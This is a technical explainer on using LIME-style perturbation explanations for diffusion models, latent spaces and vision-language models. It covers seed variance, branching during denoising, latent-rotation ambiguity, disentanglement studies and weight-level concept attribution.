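In its usual form, DDIM adds no noise after the start, so the picture depends only on the prompt and the starting noise. Other samplers add fresh noise at each step, but the seed determines that noise too. If the model, the sampler and its settings are fixed, each combination of prompt and seed gives one picture.

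### Why this picture, or what a word does on average

If a user asks why a particular picture arose, LIME has to use that picture's seed for every perturbed prompt. If the user instead asks what a word does on average, the target for each mask is the mean score over many seeds. Both approaches give each mask one number, as the regression requires.

As with sums of models, the coefficients for the averaged target are the averages of the coefficients for the individual seeds, if LIME uses the same masks and weights for every seed and does not select features. But an averaged coefficient can differ from the coefficient for every individual seed.

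In the prompt "a snowy winter road in Lapland", three words suggest snow: "snowy", "winter" and "Lapland". The target is 1 if the picture shows snow and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a third of seeds produce snow only if all three words are present, a third need at least two, and a third need at least one. The table gives the results of an equally weighted regression over the eight masks of these words.

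| Seeds | Coefficient of each word | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Need all three words | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Need any two | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Need any one | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Average over all seeds | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The target averaged over seeds rises by a third with each word, so a linear surrogate fits it perfectly, but no single seed shows this gradual rise. Deleting any one word removes the snow if the user's picture came from a seed that needs all three words, but changes nothing if the seed needs only one. The surrogate describes the distribution of pictures, so it doesn't show which case applies to the user's picture.

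### Distances between random pictures

Random variation causes a further problem when the target is a distance. Let X be the embedding of a picture from the full prompt and Y the embedding of a picture from a shortened prompt, made with independent seeds. Write μ for the mean of each and V for its total variance, the average squared distance of an embedding from its mean. The difference between the two embeddings is

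X − Y = (X − μ_X) − (Y − μ_Y) + (μ_X − μ_Y)

The first two terms have a mean of zero and are independent of each other, so the cross terms vanish when we square and average:

E‖X − Y‖² = V_X + V_Y + ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖²

Two pictures generated independently from the same prompt differ by an expected squared distance of 2V_X, where V_X is the variance of the pictures and μ_X is their mean. Deleting a word, which gives pictures with variance V_Y and mean μ_Y, changes the expected squared distance from the original pictures by (V_Y − V_X) + ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖². The word can look important because deleting it makes the pictures more varied, even if the average picture stays the same. If deleting it makes them less varied, the drop in variance can cancel the effect of a real shift in the mean.

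Comparing every new picture with one fixed original does not remove the problem. The expected squared distance is then V_Y plus the squared distance between the original and μ_Y, so it still rises as the new pictures vary more.

Suppose that pairs of pictures from the same prompt have an average squared distance of 0.40, and that pairs with a deleted word in one of the prompts have an average of 0.50. Let the standard deviation be 0.15 in both groups. With n independent pairs in each group, the standard error of the difference is

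√(2 × 0.15² / n)

With one pair per group, the standard error is 0.21, about twice the difference of 0.10 that the user is trying to detect. Ten pairs per group reduce it to 0.067. Reducing it to 0.02, a fifth of the difference, takes about 113 pairs per group, or 452 pictures for one word.

Even then the cause is unclear. The average of 0.40 means that V_X is 0.20, so the extra 0.10 could come entirely from a rise in variance to 0.30 or entirely from a shift of about 0.32 in the mean. Measuring pairs from the shortened prompt as well separates the two effects. Subtracting half of each same-prompt average from the average between prompts leaves only ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖².

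### Branching during denoising

With a fixed seed there is no random variation between runs, but the output may still change abruptly as the prompt changes. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analyses the simplest case, a dataset with only two "pictures", the numbers −1 and +1. Early in denoising, the process pulls every value towards 0. When the factor multiplying the clean picture in the noisy mixture, √α_t in the notation above, reaches √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.64, the pull towards 0 becomes a push away from it, and each value moves towards −1 or +1.

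If the sampler adds noise at every step, the noise near the critical moment almost entirely determines the outcome. Before that moment, the process cancels fluctuations by pulling values back to 0, and afterwards it does so by pulling values towards the nearer of the two numbers. With DDIM, the starting noise determines the outcome.

The same example shows how adding a word to the prompt can change the picture produced from a fixed starting value. Suppose −1 stands for a picture of the animal and +1 for a picture of sports equipment, and "a bat on a table" produces each half of the time. In one dimension, DDIM with very small steps preserves rank, so the lowest half of the starting values end at −1 and the rest at +1. A starting value of −0.1 is higher than 46% of starting values, so it produces the animal. If adding "old" raises the share of sports equipment to 60%, only the lowest 40% of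 starting values still produce the animal, and −0.1 now produces sports equipment.

For this seed, the picture stays the same as the share rises from 50% to 54%, then switches completely. Averaged over seeds, the response equals the share, so it rises smoothly. The word "old" has an average effect of 0.10 because it switches the picture for 10% of seeds and does nothing for the other 90%.

Raya and Ambrogioni also looked for branching in trained models on five image datasets, including small photographs of faces and 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures. They skipped the early part of denoising by feeding in pure noise at a later time. Picture quality stayed about the same up to a threshold and then fell sharply, as their theory predicts. The forces acting between pairs of generated pictures gave more direct evidence. They first pulled intermediate values towards a single point and later towards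 two. The split between individual pictures came well after the threshold in the quality test, which suggests that real models branch several times, with broad choices first and finer ones later. Theory also covers more than isolated points. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that Li and Chen derived bounds on the critical periods for mixtures of single-peaked clusters.

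In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to ImageNet photographs up to a chosen time and then used a diffusion model to denoise them. With little noise, only details changed. At around half of the full noising time, the subject suddenly changed too, but some of the original details remained. In one case, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears.

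To measure this, Sclocchi and colleagues passed 10,000 original pictures and their altered versions through an image classifier. The similarity of the class scores fell sharply around the halfway point, while activations in the early layers, which respond to local features, changed smoothly. The choice of target therefore matters, because a score for the subject of a picture is likely to jump at a branching point, while a score for texture or colour may change gradually.

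*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 344 starting images and 128 runs for each. The experiment tracked changes in the embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. At about 0.6 to 0.7 of the noising time, changes in different parts of the picture became correlated across its whole width, so the picture seems to switch as a whole rather than patch by patch. Both experiments varied the noise, not a prompt, so they show that the alternatives exist but don't measure how often deleting a word selects a different one.

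### Steep sensitivity to the starting noise

Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, tested how small a change in the starting noise can change what a picture shows. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the fixed prompt "High quality picture, 4k, detailed". For each of three sets of three random noises, they blended the noises in varying proportions and generated 60,000 pictures. The pictures fell into regions with similar content. Near some boundaries between regions, changing a blending proportion by 0.00001 turned a mountain into a lion. Magnifying the boundaries revealed more islands of each subject inside the other, down to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

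Lobashev and colleagues explain this by replacing each point in the two-point example with a cluster of width σ. They prove that the rate at which neighbouring values separate at the boundary grows without limit as σ shrinks. By the rank rule, the whole map from starting noise to picture has a slope of σ · e^(1/(2σ²)) at that boundary, which is 3.7 for σ = 0.5 and about 54,000 for σ = 0.2.

The slope is enormous but finite as long as the clusters have some width. The map from noise to picture is then continuous, so in Hadamard's terms the problem is severely ill-conditioned rather than ill-posed. The map has a true jump only when the clusters have zero width. The distinction matters little to a user, because rounding errors on another computer could be enough to switch a picture near a boundary. Rerunning an explanation with a fixed seed may then fail to reproduce even its reference picture.

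The mountain and lion result may not generalise far. The prompt named no subject, so the model could produce very different ones, and a prompt about a fox may leave fewer alternatives. The experiment also varied only the noise. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) states that minimal prompt changes can produce dramatically different pictures, but does not measure how often this happens.

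Yang, Feng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models* that, for common noise schedules, the network's prediction can change infinitely fast with respect to time t as t approaches 0. This result does not show that the picture changes infinitely fast when someone edits the prompt. For example, if the data have a standard normal distribution, the ideal prediction is √(1 − α_t) · x_t, and the square root has an infinite slope at t = 0 for these schedules. Such rapid change over time can make the last denoising steps inaccurate, and Yang and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the network the same time value for a group of neighbouring steps.

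### How much of the picture the seed fixes

The largest of these seed studies, *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), generated about 46 million pictures from 22,512 prompts and 1,024 seeds, using two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. A classifier learned to identify the seed from the picture alone with over 99.9% accuracy, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures or borders whatever the prompt.

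The classifier may have used faint traces in the pixels, so its accuracy does not show that the seed fixes anything a person would notice. In a more informative test of layout, the researchers combined 40 objects with 22 modifiers, as in "a red truck" and "a wooden truck", and located the object in each picture. For a given object and seed, the object's position, size and depth stayed largely the same when the modifier changed.

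Two other papers describe the same tendency. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that images generated from similar prompts and the same starting noise share pose, colour gradients and composition, so a lion and a cat may appear in nearly the same position. *EliGen* (2025) says that the starting noise typically determines the layout in conventional models, and presents a method for overriding it.

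*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* also tested when the seed affects the image, by changing it partway through 40-step DDIM runs. The change had no visible effect, and the researchers concluded that only the starting noise matters. But DDIM usually adds no noise after the start, so there may have been no later noise for the new seed to change. The test is therefore weak evidence against Raya and Ambrogioni's claim that noise added near a critical moment decides the outcome.

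Sources disagree on whether the seed also affects a picture's subject. *VisualPrompter* (2025) compared five seeds over more than a thousand prompts, found almost identical average scores, and concluded that seeds may alter the layout but hardly the meaning. However, averages over so many prompts would be stable even if individual pictures changed a lot. If scores for single pictures had a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean over 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of only 0.0095. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some starting noises give pictures that match the prompt even with weak guidance, while others give pictures that drift away from it despite strong guidance. *Golden RPG* (2026) also cites several studies in which some seeds suit a given prompt better than others. The seed can therefore determine whether a particular prompt succeeds, even when average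 scores barely differ between seeds.

### Where denoising is nearly linear

Parts of the process are much closer to linear than the boundaries suggest. Chen and colleagues shifted a noisy picture in some direction and compared the network's new estimate of the clean picture with a linear approximation's prediction. At t = 0.7 the two nearly agreed, even for large shifts. This held for several network designs and datasets, including a text-to-image model. At t = 0 the linear approximation's error was much larger.

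The two-point example shows how this fits with branching. In it, the best estimate of the clean picture is tanh[√α_t · x_t / (1 − α_t)], where tanh is an S-shaped function that is nearly straight around zero. When noise dominates, at √α_t = 0.2, the estimate rises almost linearly from about −0.2 to 0.2 as x_t goes from −1 to 1. At √α_t = 0.9, the estimate is close to a step function of x_t, reaching 0.44 at x_t = 0.1 and 0.9998 at x_t = 1.

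A small difference can also grow large over many steps, even if each step enlarges it only slightly. If each of 40 linear steps enlarged a difference by a factor of 1.3, the whole run would enlarge it about 36,000 times. Linearity at one noise level is therefore weak evidence about the complete path from prompt to picture. Chen and colleagues also varied the noisy picture rather than the prompt.

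Their editing experiments covered more than a single step. They shifted the noisy picture once, at a time between 0.5 and 0.7, and let DDIM finish the run. For suitably chosen directions, a larger shift gave a proportionally stronger edit, such as a greater change in eye size. Lobashev and colleagues likewise found nearly linear behaviour inside a region, which broke down only at the region's boundary.

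*Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) derives theoretical bounds on how quickly neighbouring paths, and therefore the resulting pictures, can separate in flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The bounds do not grow with the number of pixels, but they assume weak log-concavity, which limits how far the data may depart from a single-peaked distribution. A finite bound can still allow steep sensitivity, such as the slope of 54,000.

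LIME's linear surrogate has a reasonable chance of fitting when the perturbed prompts do not take the user's seed across a boundary between outcomes. When they do, the scores for the perturbations usually form separate clumps, which a user can see by plotting them. The surrogate still fits perfectly if the change of outcome depends on one word, as with "snowing" in the image editor, but it fits less well if the change depends on a combination of words, as with the road in Lapland.

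### Repairs and their cost

Sharing seeds between prompts can remove much of the random variation. The user generates pictures from the full and the shortened prompt with the same set of seeds and compares them seed by seed. If a score has a standard deviation of s under both prompts, and the two scores for the same seed have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average difference over n seeds is

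√(2s²(1 − ρ) / n)

With s = 0.15, a standard error of 0.02 requires 113 pictures per prompt if the seeds are independent, but only 23 if the seeds are shared and ρ = 0.8. Because the seed influences layout, a positive correlation is plausible for many scores, but frequent abrupt changes of outcome would lower it, so the user should estimate ρ in a small trial run. Sharing seeds is not possible if a commercial service does not let users set them.

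Using the same seeds for both prompts also makes the distance between identical prompts zero, because they produce identical pictures. The average squared distance is then ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² plus the total variance of X − Y. This average still includes changes that point in different directions for different seeds, so it helps show whether a word matters at all, but not what the word usually does.

Without shared seeds, testing each word of a seven-word prompt separately takes 1,808 pictures, with 113 pairs per word and 113 same-prompt pairs for comparison. At about 17 seconds per picture, the rate Dehghani recorded with LIME, this takes about eight and a half hours.

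Removing several words at once requires fewer pictures, because every picture then provides information about every word. If s is 0.15, then by the variance formula for balanced masks, 4s²/n, 225 pairs give each of the seven coefficients a standard error of 0.02. That is 450 pictures in total, about as many as the separate tests need for one word. The calculation assumes that the surrogate explains everything except random variation.

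A user with a fixed budget must also choose between more masks and more seeds per mask. Let N be the total number of pictures, K the number of seeds per mask, s_z² the variance between seeds, and s_m² the variance that a sum of word effects cannot capture. If every picture has its own seed, the variance of a coefficient is about

4(K · s_m² + s_z²) / N

The standard error is smallest when K, the number of seeds per mask, is 1. With 1,000 pictures, s_m = 0.1 and s_z = 0.15, the standard error is 0.011 with one seed per mask and 0.022 with ten. Repeating some masks with different seeds is still worthwhile, to separate random variation from interactions between words.

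Averaging over seeds does not help explain a single picture, for which the seed has to stay fixed. For context, the user can repeat the explanation with other seeds and report how the coefficients vary. In the bat example, it is useful to report that "old" switches the picture for about one seed in ten, because an average effect of 0.10 does not convey this. Finding such rare switches takes many seeds. Ten seeds would miss this one 35% of the time, and estimating its frequency with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 225 seeds.

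## Latent spaces: inputs whose coordinates have no names

The starting noise of a diffusion model is also an input, so a user who wonders why one seed produced a smiling face could use the noise's coordinates as LIME's units. Other generators have far fewer coordinates. A variational autoencoder (VAE), for example, learns to compress pictures into short lists of numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. A small VAE may use only ten numbers per picture.

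LIME can fit a regression to such coordinates, and the fit may be good, because diffusion models can respond almost linearly to changes in the noise as long as the subject of the picture stays the same. But the coefficients are much harder to interpret than those for a prompt, where deleting "snow" has a clear meaning. A latent coordinate has no name and no "off" value, and an equally good generator could mix it with all the others. POMELO avoids these problems by using a latent space only to generate altered images, which it then describes by image region.

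### Zero is an average value

Most generators draw each latent coordinate from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting a coordinate to zero therefore gives it an average value. If the coordinate controls the width of a smile, zero produces a medium smile rather than no smile. If the coordinate was already 0.02, zeroing it changes almost nothing, so LIME gives it a coefficient near zero even if it strongly affects the picture.

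Zeroing many coordinates at once causes a different problem because it shortens the latent vector. In 512 dimensions, the squared length is the sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so a typical vector has a length of about √512 ≈ 22.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Zeroing half of the coordinates reduces the length to about √256 = 16, more than nine standard deviations below the mean. The generator almost never received such a short vector in training, so its output may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour, as with a classifier that receives broken text.

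The program can avoid this in several ways. It can redraw the removed coordinates at random, which keeps the vector's length typical, but each mask then has many possible targets and the user has to average over them. It can stretch the shortened vector back to its old length, but this enlarges every remaining coordinate by about 41%. Or, instead of removing coordinates, it can shift all of them by small random amounts and regress the target on their values. Each coefficient is then a slope, the change in the target per unit change in that coordinate.

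### Rotating the latent space

Slopes avoid the problem of choosing an "off" value, but they depend on the choice of axes. Suppose that a generator G has two latent coordinates, z₁ and z₂, and that the score of its picture is 3z₁. The slopes are (3, 0), so only the first coordinate seems to matter. Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees, which gives the new coordinates

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

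A second generator takes u₁ and u₂, rotates them back to z₁ and z₂, and passes those to G. Since z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, the score is now about 2.12u₁ + 2.12u₂, so the slopes are (2.12, 2.12) and both coordinates seem to matter equally.

The two generators produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. The density of a standard normal vector in d dimensions is

p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖z‖²/2)

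The density of a standard normal vector depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation does not change, so a rotated standard normal vector is also standard normal. Let u = Qz, where z is standard normal and Q is any rotation matrix. The generator G′(u) = G(Qᵀu) has the same output distribution as G, because Qᵀ undoes the rotation. If G begins by multiplying z by a weight matrix W, then G′ is the same network with WQᵀ in place of W. Nobody could tell from the generated pictures, however many there were, which of the two networks made them.

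At the point z = (1, 1), masking the first generator's input by setting coordinates to zero gives the coefficients (3, 0). The second generator makes the same picture, with the same score, from u = (0, 1.41), but its coefficients are (0, 3), which puts all of the importance on the second coordinate instead of the first.

In Hadamard's terms, the regression for one fixed generator still has a unique solution, but the question of which latent factors matter for the picture has no unique answer. This ambiguity does not arise for prompts, because the user supplies the words and cannot enter a 45-degree mixture of "fox" and "snow".

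Some quantities stay the same under a rotation. The gradient g, the list of all the slopes, turns with the space, but its length remains √(2.12² + 2.12²) = 3. Moving the same distance along the gradient also changes the picture in the same way in both generators. A user can therefore report how fast the score rises in the steepest direction and show the pictures along it. For any other direction d, the rate of change is the dot product g · d, which also stays the same if d turns with the space.

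*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) finds similar directions without needing a score. It uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its latent coordinates. The Jacobian's singular vectors are perpendicular directions that change the predicted picture the most. Rotating the latent space rotates these directions, but the resulting changes in the picture stay the same.

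A more complicated transformation can change even the length of the gradient. Suppose we turn each point in the plane about the origin by an angle (in radians) equal to its distance from the origin. This also preserves the normal distribution, because it preserves areas and distances from the origin. But it changes the distances between neighbouring points, and at z = (0, 1) the gradient of the score 3z₁ grows in length from 3 to about 4.24. Only the pictures, their scores and their probabilities do not depend on the coordinates.

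### When latent factors can be identified

A representation is disentangled if each coordinate controls a separate factor, such as the colour or size of an object. LIME's coefficients would be much easier to read if training reliably produced such coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that training cannot do this without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

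Their theorem covers any latent distribution with a density and two or more independent coordinates. For each such distribution, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. If the coordinates are uniform, for example, one such transformation converts each into a normal variable, rotates the result, and converts back. An algorithm given only pictures cannot distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones.

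More information about the generator or the data can remove the ambiguity. Locatello and colleagues mention independent component analysis, which recovers independent, non-normal factors if the generator is linear. For instance, two uniform coordinates fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, so we can identify the original axes from the shape of the data. A non-linear generator can bend the diamond back into a square, and then the shape no longer identifies the axes. Locatello and colleagues suggest using other information, such as the order of frames in a video, which pictures belong together, or labels.

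The theorem does not rule out that real networks and datasets have enough structure for training to find the right factors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs, using six training objectives, six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The datasets contained simple images with known factors, so the researchers could measure disentanglement directly.

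On average, the training objective explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. The objective and the regularization strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the seed. Retraining a model can therefore change what its coordinates mean, so an explanation that refers to "coordinate 4" may not apply to the retrained model.

Choosing good settings in advance was also difficult. Settings that scored well on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when tested with the same measure and dataset but a new seed. This fell to 59.3% on a randomly chosen dataset, and to 54.9% if the measure was random too. Scoring requires labels or a known generator, which a user trying to name unknown coordinates does not have. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*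 (2020), adds that what counts as disentangled can depend on the measure.

These experiments used small models with ten latent coordinates, so the percentages may not carry over to large image generators, although the theorem does not depend on model size.

### Directions with names

Researchers can look for directions with a recognisable effect instead of interpreting the coordinates. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) did this in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, without changing the diffusion models' weights. Many diffusion models predict noise with a U-Net, a network that compresses the noisy picture step by step and then expands it again. Kwon and colleagues edited the activations at the network's narrowest point, which they call h-space.

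Each direction gets its name from a pair of text prompts, such as "face" and "smiling face". CLIP converts both prompts into vectors, and the difference between the vectors represents smiling. A small network then learns which shift in h-space moves CLIP's vector for the picture in the same direction, with a penalty for changing the picture too much. Training took about 20 minutes on three GPUs and used 1,000 samples.

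The researchers showed 80 people 40 sets of pictures and asked them to compare the edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model for each attribute. For faces and attributes similar to the training data, people chose the h-space edit as the more natural change of attribute 88.1% of the time. The figure was 59.8% for faces in styles absent from the training data, such as Pixar characters, and 71.8% for churches.

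The study is good evidence that the edits look convincing, but it does not measure what else changed besides the smile. CLIP both defines "smiling" and guides the search, so if CLIP associates smiling with make-up, the direction may add make-up too.

Kwon and colleagues also report that the same shift has the same effect on different pictures, that a larger shift has a stronger effect, and that shifts for different attributes can be combined. These properties would make named directions suitable units for a linear surrogate, but the main evidence for them is example pictures rather than a measure of fit. Kwon and colleagues say their edits seldom change the overall style or objects at the edge of a picture. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) finds that h-space does contain information about style, since pictures by different artists form separate clusters there at every noise level shown. A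 classifier could therefore tell the artists apart, but moving from one cluster to another might also change things other than style.

The size of a shift has no natural unit. Each DDIM step uses the predicted noise twice, first to estimate the clean picture and then to add some noise back. Kwon and colleagues apply the shift only to the first use, because its effects through the two uses would nearly cancel. At α_t = 0.36, with a step that raises α by 0.1%, adding 1 to the predicted noise changes the next noisy picture by about −0.80 if applied only to the first use, but by about −0.0006 if applied to both.

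Researchers disagree about whether this asymmetry is necessary. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) reports that shifting h-space for both uses barely changes the image, as Kwon and colleagues found. But *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* reports very similar edits when a rescaled shift is applied to both. The findings are compatible if a larger shift makes up for the cancellation and its small effects add up over many steps. "One unit of smile" can be a very different amount under the two procedures, so a LIME user has to report the procedure and the shift size along with the coefficient.

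A user can also skip the latent space and perturb pictures with named edits. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag) explains image classifiers this way. A vision-language model lists attributes for a subject, such as the beak shape and wing pattern of birds, and a diffusion-based editor changes each attribute in a set of pictures. An attribute's importance is the average change in the classifier's score before conversion to a probability. In one case, adding a collar made an animal much more likely to be classified as a dog, perhaps because more of the dogs in the training pictures wore collars.

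In their user study on birds, people picked the correct attribute 88.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% for StylEx, which finds directions in the latent space of another kind of generator, and 53% for Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions. The study tests whether people can recognise the change, which is necessary for giving it a useful name, but not whether the editor changed anything else that affected the classifier.

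Named directions answer the rotation argument, because each name refers to a change in the picture and the direction rotates with the latent space. The regression can then use "smile" and "glasses" as units, as it would use words. However, the explanation covers only the attributes on the list. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) point out in *Decoding Diffusion* that existing methods often need people to interpret the directions or can train only a limited number of them.

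### Describing the effect of each coordinate

*LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) starts with the coordinates rather than with names, and asks a language model that accepts images to describe what each coordinate does. For a VAE, it sets one coordinate to −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 while keeping the others fixed, and generates a picture for each value. This avoids the problem of zeroing many coordinates, because the vector's length changes little. In 512 dimensions, setting one coordinate to 3 increases the typical length from 22.6 to about 22.8. For diffusion models, it moves along a latent direction at five strengths.

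The prompt to the language model includes an assumption about the generator. If the generator is supposed to be disentangled, the program shows two rows of pictures that differ in the value of another coordinate or direction, and the prompt states that both rows show the same pattern of change. The program collects several answers and measures their average similarity. If the average is below 0.2617, it reports that there is no clear explanation. Otherwise it chooses the answer most similar to the rest.

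Zhu and colleagues compared the answers with descriptions by three human annotators. The table gives their results for GPT-4o on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Each of the last two columns gives results with one part of the method left out.

| Generator and pictures | GPT-4o alone | Full method | Without stated assumption | Without certainty check |
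|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 3D shapes | 29.8 | 49.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 |
| VAE, faces | 37.1 | 55.7 | 32.7 | 48.8 |
| VAE, 2D shapes | 16.2 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 37.2 |
| Diffusion model, faces | 3.5 | 35.3 | 4.2 | 27.4 |

The stated assumption accounts for most of the improvement. It leads the language model to expect a shared pattern, which helps if the generator is disentangled but can lead the model to describe a nonexistent pattern if it is not. The VAE in the table uses one of the six objectives that Locatello and colleagues tested, and their results give little reason to assume it is disentangled.

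The comparison also favours the method. The annotators saw the same images and prompts as the language model, so both may have copied phrases such as "pattern of change", which would raise the score. Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2617 to match the annotators' judgements across all the datasets, so the certainty check might work less well on new data. Similar answers show only that the language model is consistent, since it could make the same mistake each time.

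With Stable Diffusion, part of a direction's name comes from the user. In one test, the generator received the word "rabbit", and the prompt to the language model also mentioned this property. The language model described a cat gradually turning into a rabbit-like creature, which fits the pictures, but it did not discover the direction's meaning independently. Zhu and colleagues also note that GPT-4o had trouble recognising fine facial features, positions and orientations. Newer models may do better.

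Better descriptions would not make the coordinates unique. If one coordinate widens a smile and another adds age, rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces a coordinate that does both, and "the person becomes older and smiles more" would describe it accurately. The method also describes what a coordinate can do over its whole range, but does not measure how much it mattered in a particular picture.

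### Attributing a concept to parts of the model

A third approach perturbs components of the model instead of parts of the input. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, treat each weight of Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a unit and set it to zero. This does remove the unit, because a weight of zero passes nothing on. The target J measures how strongly the model responds to a concept such as "parachute", and the surrogate is linear in the mask, as in LIME.

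Fitting the regression directly would be very expensive. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that needed 100,000 perturbations to explain one prediction of an image classifier and 200,000 for a language model. They instead estimate the coefficient of each weight wᵢ from a derivative:

αᵢ ≈ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. In the erasing experiments, J is the squared difference between the noise predictions with and without the concept. This is normally well above zero for the unaltered model, so the objection to gSMILE's Taylor argument, that a distance is at its minimum for the original input, does not apply.

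The estimate can still fail when weights interact. If J = w₁w₂ and both weights are 1, each weight has a score of 1, so the surrogate predicts that removing both will lower J by 2. J actually falls by 1. The researchers therefore consider only small sets of weights. In 1,000 random removals of such sets, the predicted changes correlated well with the actual changes.

In a stronger test, the researchers used the scores to erase objects. For each of ten objects, they removed the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores, generated 500 pictures, and ran a separate image classifier on them. On average, the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised the intended object fell from 78.2% to 1.8% for the erased object and to 71.2% for the other nine. Removing these weights therefore had a large and fairly specific effect on the chosen object, though Nguyen and colleagues' hypothesis that other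 concepts would be unaffected is too strong.

The researchers also removed weights whose negative scores suggest that they suppress a concept. Recognition of cassette players rose from 7.2% to 27.6%, and of chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%. The erasing test is less circular than an ordinary deletion test, because the classifier judged new pictures and played no part in calculating the scores. The test with negative scores is less independent, because they calculated those scores from five photographs per object that the same classifier had recognised correctly.

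Here the user names the concepts in the prompt, but a weight is identified only by its position in the network, which is partly arbitrary. When one matrix multiplies another with nothing in between, AB = (AQᵀ)(QB) for any rotation Q, so the individual weights can change without changing the model's behaviour. Attention layers allow a similar rotation. Removing a set of weights has a definite effect on a particular trained model, but "this weight stores parachutes" may not be true of another network that makes identical pictures. The scores also average over many pictures of a concept, so they do not explain why one picture came out as it did.

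### Outputs that are unlabelled vectors

In the reverse case, the units have names but the output does not. A network may convert a photograph into a vector for searching or grouping, and none of the vector's coordinates has a known meaning. Explaining one coordinate at a time would bring back the rotation problem. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, instead combine all the coordinates into one target:

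g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃)

Here f(x) is the vector for the original input, f(x̃) is the vector for a perturbed copy, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Rotating both vectors together leaves the inner product unchanged. For methods whose scores normally add up to the target minus a constant, Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the new scores add up to the squared length of f(x) minus a constant. They list LIME among these methods, but LIME's usual settings do not guarantee that its scores add up this way.

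Suppose the original vector is (2, 1), one image region contributes (2, 0), and another contributes (0, 1). The target is 5 when the mask keeps both regions, 4 when it keeps only the first, 1 when it keeps only the second, and 0 when it keeps neither. The regression gives the regions coefficients of 4 and 1, which add up to 5, the squared length of the original vector.

Unlike a distance, the inner product keeps additive effects additive. In the photosynthesis example, if the vector is just the length of the answer, the inner product is 100 times the length of the new answer, so the coefficients are also 100 times those for length, or −5,000 for "briefly" and +5,000 for "with examples". The same target could replace the embedding distance that gSMILE uses for image generators.

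However, the inner product can miss large changes in the vector. If removing a region changes the vector from (2, 1) to (1, 3), the inner product with the original vector is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, the same as before. The region seems not to matter, although the new vector points in a very different direction. Comparing the inner product with the ordinary distance would reveal such cases.

The result also depends on the origin of the vector space. Adding (0, 10) to every vector leaves all the distances between pictures unchanged, but the original vector becomes (2, 11). The first region's coefficient stays at 4, while the second region's rises from 1 to 11, which reverses their ranking. A user can fix the origin by subtracting the average vector of a reference set of pictures, but must then say which pictures the set contains.

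Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined maps of the pixels that influence single latent coordinates in VAEs trained for disentanglement. How easy these maps were to interpret seemed unrelated to how strongly the training had disentangled the coordinates.

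## Vision-language models: when the answer depends on image and text together

Vision-language models avoid the main difficulties that latent spaces and random noise create for LIME, because the units LIME perturbs can be named and the model's scores often provide a definite output to explain. But the effect of a word often depends on what is in the picture, and LIME's surrogate can only add up separate effects.

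### Hiding words and image regions

One mask can cover both the image and the text. If a photograph has 16 regions and its caption has eight words, each mask has 24 entries, and the program must replace every unit it removes with something else. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) replaces hidden words with a special token that marks a gap and sets the pixels of hidden image patches to zero. It uses smaller patches for longer texts so that the image and the text have similar numbers of units.

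The fill can affect the answer. If the question is "What colour is the wall?", a grey patch over the wall suggests the answer "grey". A fill unrelated to the question can also change a model's output. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, deleted or blurred randomly chosen pixels in photographs, or replaced them with the average colour. Image classifiers sometimes changed their predictions even though most of the content was still visible.

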